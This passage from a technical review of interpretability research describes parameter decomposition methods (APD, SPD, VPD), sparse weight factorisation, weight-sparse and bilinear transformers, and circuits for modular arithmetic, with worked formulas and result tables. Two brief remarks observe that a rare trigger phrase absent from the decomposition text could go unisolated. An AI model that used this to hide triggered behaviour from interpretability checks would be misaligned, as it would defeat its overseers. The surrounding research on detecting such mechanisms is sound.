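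SVD has a more basic limitation when a network uses superposition. The three features stored in two dimensions, described earlier, correspond to a matrix with one column per feature:

    W = | 1   −0.50   −0.50 |
        | 0    0.87   −0.87 |

This matrix has rank two, so SVD can produce only two pieces. One valid result is

    | 1   −0.50   −0.50 |     | 0    0       0    |
    | 0    0       0    |  +  | 0    0.87   −0.87 |

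The first piece mixes all three features and the second mixes two. The two singular values are equal here, so SVD does not give a unique answer. The natural description has three pieces, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. SVD cannot find these pieces because the three columns are not perpendicular, and because W has rank two, which limits SVD to two pieces.

### Pieces that are rarely needed

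A matrix can be written as a sum of more pieces than its rank in infinitely many ways, so a method needs a criterion that favors the three columns. Parameter decomposition methods look for pieces that are each needed for only a few inputs. When only feature 2 is active, the middle column alone gives the right result, whereas with the SVD both pieces are needed.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each APD component has a value for every parameter in the network, and the components add up to the original parameters. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. A penalty also keeps each component's matrices close to low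 rank.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that APD was impractical even for fairly small networks. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network. Users had to choose k in advance, and only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer in toy networks whose mechanisms were known. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. In some tests, the weights APD recovered were about 10 per cent too small.

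Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. Instead of using gradients and a fixed k, it trains a function to score each piece's causal importance, g, on each input. A score of 0 means removing the piece should make no difference, and a score of 1 means the piece has to stay. Training checks the scores by multiplying each piece by a random number between g and 1 and comparing the network's output with the original output.

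SPD worked well on toy networks. One network stores five features in two dimensions. SPD had 20 pieces available to describe it and used five, one per feature, with almost exactly the right directions and sizes. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 pieces, but the network used them together, so they amounted to one mechanism of rank 50. APD had divided that second matrix into about 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of the setting k.

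Other researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but according to Bushnaq and colleagues, no application of SPD had tested whether removing deliberately chosen pieces would damage the output. When they trained decompositions of language models without such a test, an optimiser could find sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random. They also saw signs that some pieces contributed to two unrelated computations, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

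### The loss function of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues addressed both problems with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they published in May 2026. VPD writes each matrix as rank-one pieces plus a remainder, Δ:

    W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

A separate scoring network takes in the original model's activations and gives every piece an importance g for every token. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by

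    m = g + (1 − g) × r,   with r between 0 and 1

A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, and VPD always treats the remainder this way. Training adjusts the pieces and the scoring network together to reduce a loss with five terms, shown here with the weightings that Bushnaq and colleagues used:

    loss = 0.5    × D(worst r found)
         + 0.5    × D(random r)
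         + 0.0002 × Σ gᵖ
         + 0.0001 × Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + S)
         + 10⁷    × (mean squared entry of Δ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. Both sums run over all the pieces and are averages per token. S is the total of gᵖ for one piece across a batch of text. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings a sum of gᵖ over the pieces closer to a count of those with g above zero.

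The first two terms penalize changes in the output when pieces are removed. The third rewards low scores, because otherwise the scoring network could give every piece a 1 and no piece would be removed. The last term keeps the remainder small, so that the pieces account for nearly all the weights.

The fourth term favours two specialised pieces over one piece that does both jobs. Suppose a batch contains 32,768 tokens and one piece is fully important on half of them. That piece adds 0.5 × log₂(16,385), or about 7.0, to the sum in the fourth term. Two pieces that are each fully important on a quarter of the tokens add 2 × 0.25 × log₂(8,193), or about 6.5. The third term is the same in both cases.

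### Why the removals are adversarial

By VPD's standard, an explanation of the model's output on some input is faithful if the important pieces still produce that output whatever happens to the others. This is stricter than requiring the same output when all the others are removed at once. If one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both pieces count as important under VPD.

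The stricter rule excludes fake explanations. Somebody could invent a separate piece for every training text, choose its values so that it gives the right output by itself, and add one last piece to make the sum equal the original weights. Each text would then need only one piece, but nobody would learn from the pieces how the network works. The rule excludes this trick because a piece no longer gives the right output when some of the other invented pieces remain in place. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one sentence and a second set is enough for another, the two sets together should be enough for both.

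Random removals test this rule weakly when there are many pieces. Suppose 500 pieces judged unimportant each raise a score by 0.1 and 500 others each lower it by 0.1. If r is random for each piece, the total typically changes by about 0.9, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary that removes only the pieces that lower the score raises it by 50. Random tests would almost never find that combination, but an optimiser can find it by following the gradient of the error.

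An adversarial test can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, those 1,000 pieces might belong to circuits that are inactive on this input and contribute only slight interference. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to call such pieces unimportant, but an adversary can make all their small errors point the same way. They therefore evaluate a decomposition by making the adversary use a single r for each piece across a whole batch of text, so it must rely on systematic faults. They don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

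### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, containing about 28 million parameters, and left out the embedding and unembedding. VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used 9,972. On average, 205 of those were important for each token.

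The whole set of pieces is not a shorter description of the model. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. The description is shorter for an individual token, which uses 205 pieces containing at most 790,000 numbers in total.

The researchers ran the model on these pieces without the remainder and measured its loss when predicting text. They also looked up how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

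| Pieces in the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had reached 2.94 after only 12 per cent of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the important pieces leave out much of what the model learned later.

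Adversarial removal did more damage, and the damage grew as the optimiser took more steps:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The adversary could alter only what the scoring network had scored as unimportant, so many of those scores were, strictly speaking, wrong. Some of this damage may come from interference, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable.

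They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained the usual way, to imitate each layer separately. VPD lost this advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. The best of those transcoders increased the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD, but they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by about 3 when they received activations altered by the transcoders before them. VPD's results hardly depended on which activations it received.

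Transcoders and VPD also differed when the researchers made more units available. The number of units the transcoders used rose almost in proportion, because transcoders tend to use extra capacity to divide broad features into narrower ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly different count) whether it had half or four times the usual number available. This suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on the method's settings.

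### Computations spread across attention heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a network can divide one computation among several heads. VPD's pieces belong to a layer's whole query or key matrix, so a single piece can affect every head. Splitting both matrices also splits the attention score into a sum over pairs of pieces:

    score = Σ (v_q·x) × (u_q·u_k) × (v_k·y)

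Here x and y are the activations at the current token and at an earlier one. The middle factor comes from the weights and does not depend on the text. (The model also rotates the vectors in this factor by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens.)

In the second layer, one query piece is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key piece on 99.8 per cent. The middle factor for this pair is large at short distances in several heads, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing other query pieces had almost no effect.

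Other pairs are more selective. One query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and two key pieces respond to "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", but they can also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Predicting "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of them that preserves this one prediction. The strongest connections among those pieces form two pathways. One begins at "princess", where pieces of the first MLP layer respond to female words. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". Removing one piece of that layer's attention output from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway begins at "lost" and raises the scores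 of pronouns that can follow a verb.

When the researchers removed all but six pieces, the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895. This doesn't show that the six explain the prediction, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could leave some of the other pieces in place. A set of 150 pieces, chosen to withstand such tests, kept the probability at 0.443. This larger set includes pieces that suppress other possible outputs, and the researchers did not try to explain all of it.

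Many published methods for finding circuits remove everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. Bushnaq and colleagues believe these methods probably have the same problem. If so, some small circuits in the literature can produce a behaviour on their own but describe only a fraction of what the network does.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a description of a piece is right, it should be possible to predict what happens when somebody changes the piece. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. In the third layer they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its output direction with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o":

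    new W = W − (u + α û) vᵀ

Here û has length 1 and points in the direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative when this piece responds to an emoticon. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and the edit had limited effects on other text.

The researchers compared this edit with LoRA adapters trained for the same matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples changed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit did, but changed the model's behaviour on other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better on both measures. The edit is good evidence that the researchers understood this piece, but it is not yet a better way to modify a model than training an adapter. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

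Singular vectors allow similar edits. *From Weights to Concepts* shows that strengthening or weakening individual singular values in CLIP, without retraining, made the model less sensitive to misleading correlations and unsafe content and improved its performance on some classification tasks.

### Cost and dependence on data

VPD takes a lot of computation for the size of the model. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that the scoring network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. Training the scoring network alone therefore took about twice as much computation as training the original model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Larger models will probably need larger scoring networks, and the method also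 has several settings that need careful tuning.

Nobody interprets the pieces from the weights alone, either. VPD needs text to learn them, and a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each piece after seeing up to 30 passages in which that piece was important. Some labels missed part of what a piece responds to. For example, one piece in the "princess" pathway responds to female names but also to other contexts, including scientific ones.

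This dependence matters for rare behaviour, such as a reaction to a ten-token trigger phrase that never appears in the text used for the decomposition. The weights responsible would still be included in the sum of the pieces, but VPD's training would not reward separating them into their own piece, and the scoring network would never have been trained on an input where they matter.

### Sparse factors for larger models

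Yan and colleagues published a cheaper method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, in August 2026. It approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

    W ≈ A B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but every piece connects to only a few input and output dimensions. The method fixes the number of nonzero entries and looks for the A and B that minimise

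    average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of activations h. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so the method alternates between improving A and improving B. It needs no scoring network. A version without any data simply makes AB as close as possible to W, which can waste nonzero entries on directions that the model rarely uses.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, to models from the Qwen2.5 family and to Qwen3.5-27B. It matched the accuracy of transcoders and other methods with less than 1 per cent of their data, and its circuits usually needed fewer connections. However, in the tests on the Qwen models, the researchers replaced only one MLP matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, and had to retrain the nonzero entries. The retraining makes it less certain that the new matrices work the same way as the originals.

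They also compared their method with a modified VPD, because the original did not reproduce the model accurately enough when applied to a single matrix. Their circuit tests replace each piece outside the circuit with its average activation and do not use an adversary, so some of their small circuits could be incomplete in the same way as the six-piece circuit for "her". Having few connections helps a reader only if the dimensions they link are interpretable, and individual neurons often are not.

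### Whether a network has one set of mechanisms

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, a good method should find the same set every time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starting points. They matched each unit from one run with the most similar unit from another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means two units point in the same direction.

| Units compared | Average similarity between runs |
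|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| VPD input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD output directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |

The similarity of two whole pieces is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions, so it is lower than either. Even so, the runs agreed far more than they would by chance, but much less than if they had all found the same pieces.

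Two runs might find the same mechanisms but divide them into different pieces, which would be a harmless disagreement. In a toy network, for example, SPD found a mechanism of rank 50 that it could have divided into 50 pieces in many equally good ways. Grouping pieces that are important on the same tokens should remove this kind of disagreement, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. This may be partly because the researchers had not tuned the grouping method carefully.

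They also suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Two runs could then produce decompositions that both correctly predict the effect of removing or editing a piece, but differ in how many mechanisms they identify and what those mechanisms are.

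## Can networks be trained so that their weights are readable?

Superposition makes the weights of an ordinary network hard to read, and splitting them into more readable parts after training takes a lot of compute and works imperfectly. Researchers can instead build a network whose weights are easier to read from the start. One way is to force most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Another is to remove the nonlinear function from the MLP layers, which allows an exact analysis of each layer's weights.

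### Holding most weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps starts at all of them and falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that could take input from 2,048 channels of the residual stream may then have only a few incoming weights, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

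These models keep one dense part, a 2,048 × 2,048 table with a score for every pair of successive tokens, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The table is large but easy to read, like the one for a transformer with no layers.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, an optimiser searches for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or adds to one channel of the residual stream. The optimiser freezes every node outside the set at its average activation on the training data.

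Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted general code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine nonzero weights between them. It works like this:

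    detector(j)  = positive if token j is (" or ('
    type(j)      = positive if token j is (", negative if it is ('
    attention(j) ∝ exp(c × detector(j))
    output       = sum over j of attention(j) × type(j)

Two neurons in the first MLP layer compute the detector and the type from each token's embedding. A later attention head compares the detector with a nearly constant positive number, c, so it attends mainly to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the current position. A positive output makes a double closing quotation mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single one more likely.

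The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit. A person could examine all 41, even those that matter only on text nobody has run through the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that a reader could understand this circuit without examples of the task.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close too many. Both attacks worked. This is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small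 size, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict failures outside the original task.

But the bracket circuit would be much harder to find by reading. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

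### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can give the right answers without reflecting how the network produces them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them in a similar way. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found, but several tests showed that the circuits could misrepresent how the models worked.

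One test used a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. For a sensible task, choosing "she" or "he", the circuit had about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so two rules fitted them:

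- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The original model got 81 per cent of sentences right when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But when Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, many of the 77 circuits that performed well enough followed the second rule and failed on almost all same-gender sentences.

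Pruning can also change what the parts do. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence before pruning, but equally to every token afterwards. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names. Someone who studied the pruned circuit would not learn that the original model computes where to attend.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The optimiser can find a set of removals whose effects happen to combine into the right answer. The six-piece circuit for "her" similarly worked only when all the other pieces were absent. In the comments on the article, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and recommended adversarial removals like those in VPD.

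Drori's results may exaggerate the problem in the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average activation. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in Drori's experiments, although another commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues also accept that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs. The bracket circuit has better support because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

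Yan and colleagues found a related problem in a sparse model they trained themselves. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit hardly reduced performance or even improved it. But about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, so the result may not apply to much sparser models.

### Describing one weight at a time

The July 2026 study of individual parameters described earlier removes only one weight at a time from the full model, so it avoids pruning. It compares four transformers: OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on stories, and Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on general text.

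For each weight, a language model writes up to 100 Python functions that guess when the weight matters. One such function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers then test each function in two ways:

    recovery = share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns
               when the weight is present only where the function is true
    inverse  = the same share when the weight is present only where it is false

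A weight passes if its best function has a recovery of at least 75 per cent and an inverse of at most 25 per cent, and is true for no more than half of the tokens. A function true for a random half of the tokens would score about 50 per cent on both measures and fail. The researchers repeat the test on text that the language model did not see when writing the functions.

Between 12 and 31 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed. A few per cent of the weights in the dense models passed a single check on new text, but almost none passed reliably across ten samples. The comparison between Drori's two models is especially useful because both were trained on the same stories.

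These percentages partly measure the language model's skill at writing descriptions. Changing the language model altered them by up to 30 percentage points, although the four transformers stayed in the same order. The percentages also depend on which tokens the functions can use. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and 0.75 is a pass. Functions of this kind also can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role.

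The test shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation. Even so, reading weights can reveal more than labelling neurons does. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs, such as "whispered". Its incoming weights show that verbs of thinking, such as "believed", suppress it.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. They expect some improvement but do not think sparse models can ever be as efficient as dense ones.

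Making a model sparser without making it larger also worsens its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights makes better predictions and has smaller circuits, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This was still a problem in November 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

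Converting an existing model may take less training than starting from scratch. Yan and colleagues rewrote GPT-2's matrices as sparse factors and retrained them on 20.6 million tokens. The result predicted text as well as a model with the same number of nonzero weights trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens (a loss of 3.44 compared with 3.45). However, the 20.6 million tokens don't include GPT-2's original training.

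### Layers without a nonlinear function

Bilinear MLPs are much cheaper. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's effect depends on its nonlinear function, so nobody can summarise the layer with one fixed table of connections. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this to analyse layers exactly. If an output adds up the neurons with coefficients p, then

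    output = Σ pₐ (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx
    Q      = ½ Σ pₐ (wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ)

Each entry of Q gives the effect of one pair of inputs on the output. Q depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every x. It is also symmetric, which means that it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The output is therefore exactly

    output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

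Each term depends on how far the input points along one direction, and the directions do not interact. A reader can start with the largest eigenvalues and ignore the rest if they are small.

Suppose there is one neuron, which multiplies x₁ by x₂. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

    x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the output is 1. The neuron therefore detects when both inputs are present.

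Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It needs two inputs, a negation and a feature that predicts negative words. Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, one positive (0.62) and one negative (−0.66). An approximation using only those two terms has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but two terms also approximated most other features well when those features were active.

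The method worked especially well on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the leading eigenvectors resemble the top and bottom strokes. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01 per cent. In a network trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also showed a reliance on rarely active pixels at the edge of the image, a weakness that ordinary test images would seldom reveal. Without running the network, the researchers used this weakness to design patterns that made it misread digits.

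The method is harder to use in deep networks. It needs a meaningful output to analyse, and inside a language model the researchers got these outputs from sparse autoencoders, which need data. Eigenvectors, like the pieces found by SVD, also have to be perpendicular, so they may mix features in superposition. Each added bilinear layer also doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together, from two with one layer to 4,096 with 12, even without counting attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a way to compare whole networks of this kind without writing out all the products, but the comparison does not explain what either network does.

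### What a readable network says about a dense one

A company could avoid having to interpret a dense model by using a readable one instead. Bilinear models might perform well enough for this. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a 500-million-parameter model with bilinear layers and a modified form of attention needed about 4 per cent more data to match an ordinary model. The author estimates that the true difference is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. Many current models already multiply two weighted sums in their MLP layers, but they first apply a nonlinear function to one of them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that removing that function means training a new model from scratch.

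Further training can also make part of an existing model more readable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that makes a model's attention sparse without increasing its original loss. The MLP weights stay dense, and the researchers warn against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

A separate readable model can at best give researchers an idea of what to look for in dense models already in use. The long-list attack that Gao and colleagues derived from their sparse model also worked on dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also predicted many of the same tokens poorly, but this is weaker evidence that they work alike, because two models can fail on the same token for different reasons.

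Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model more closely to a particular dense model by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. These experiments show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate, but not that they compute it by the same steps.

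A bridge is also trained only on the text that researchers run through both models, so the sparse model is not trained to copy a reaction to a trigger phrase that is missing from that text.

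## Which small networks have been fully understood?

Researchers have worked out how a transformer with about 227,000 parameters adds whole numbers, but not how a network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Which networks count as fully understood also depends on the definition of full understanding.

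### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

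The trained network turns addition into rotation. Its embedding places each number n on several circles at once, at the position

    angle = k × n / 113 of a full turn

where k is a whole number called the frequency, different for each circle. With k = 14, the number 60 is at 840/113 turns, which is seven full turns and 49/113 of another. The number 70 is at 76/113 of a turn. Adding 49 and 76 gives 125, or one full turn and 12/113 of another. The number 17 is at the same point, because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12. Full turns drop out of the angles just as multiples of 113 drop out of the sum.

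The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add the angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, with k = 14, a = 60 and b = 70:

    cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
                  = (−0.91)(−0.47) − (0.41)(−0.88)
                  = 0.79

This is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine. The attention and MLP layers approximate these products. The output matrices then score each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

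One frequency would leave very little margin for error. On the circle with k = 14, the number 25 is only 1/113 of a turn from 17 and scores 0.998 against 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, three of the possible answers to 60 + 70 would score as follows:

| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
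| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Part of the evidence for this algorithm comes from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps neurons to output scores has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its overall size. Such regularity would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

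The researchers also ran the network on every pair of numbers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. The other 79 neurons fitted less well. The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
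| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network is useless without the ten directions. Two of the other changes lowered the loss. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies to produce its answers, but it also means that the description leaves out something the network does. Someone who predicted the loss from the description alone would get a slightly lower figure than the network's actual loss.

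The description also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training using only the five frequencies, and it began to fall well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The network built the trigonometric algorithm gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while it still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values during training, then removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during this last phase.

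### Other networks that do arithmetic

Researchers disagree about whether this modular addition network is fully understood. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) agrees. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the transformer uses Fourier features but says that fully explaining how it does the addition is still difficult, especially in theory. Identifying the algorithm also does not explain why training produced it.

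Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly consistent results when they varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data, but consistency within one family of networks does not show what a slightly different family will learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other group operations.

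Multiplication shows how much can depend on choosing the right basis. Earlier researchers had looked at networks trained on modular multiplication through the same Fourier transform and found every frequency in use, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, they had used the wrong transform. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are

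    3¹ = 3    3² = 2    3³ = 6    3⁴ = 4    3⁵ = 5    3⁶ = 1

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can treat them as powers of 3, add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 − 7 = 5. After the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the embedding used only a few frequencies and the neurons formed clear groups. The weights were the same as before, but in the original order they looked disorderly to anyone who did not already suspect this algorithm.

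### Surprise accounting

A description such as "it adds angles" does not specify how much of the network's performance it explains. ARC proposes a numerical standard for this and applies it to AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which it released in January 2026. Each network performs a task that large language models can do easily. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

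The standard, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss costs one bit. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without any explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 correct guesses, or 1,000 bits. An explanation can remove that surprise by deducing the result from facts about the weights, but those facts may be surprising too. If the deduction needs two numbers to match to within one part in 2,048, for example, that match costs 11 bits. The full cost is

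    total surprise = surprise of the facts in the explanation
                     + surprise that remains in the performance

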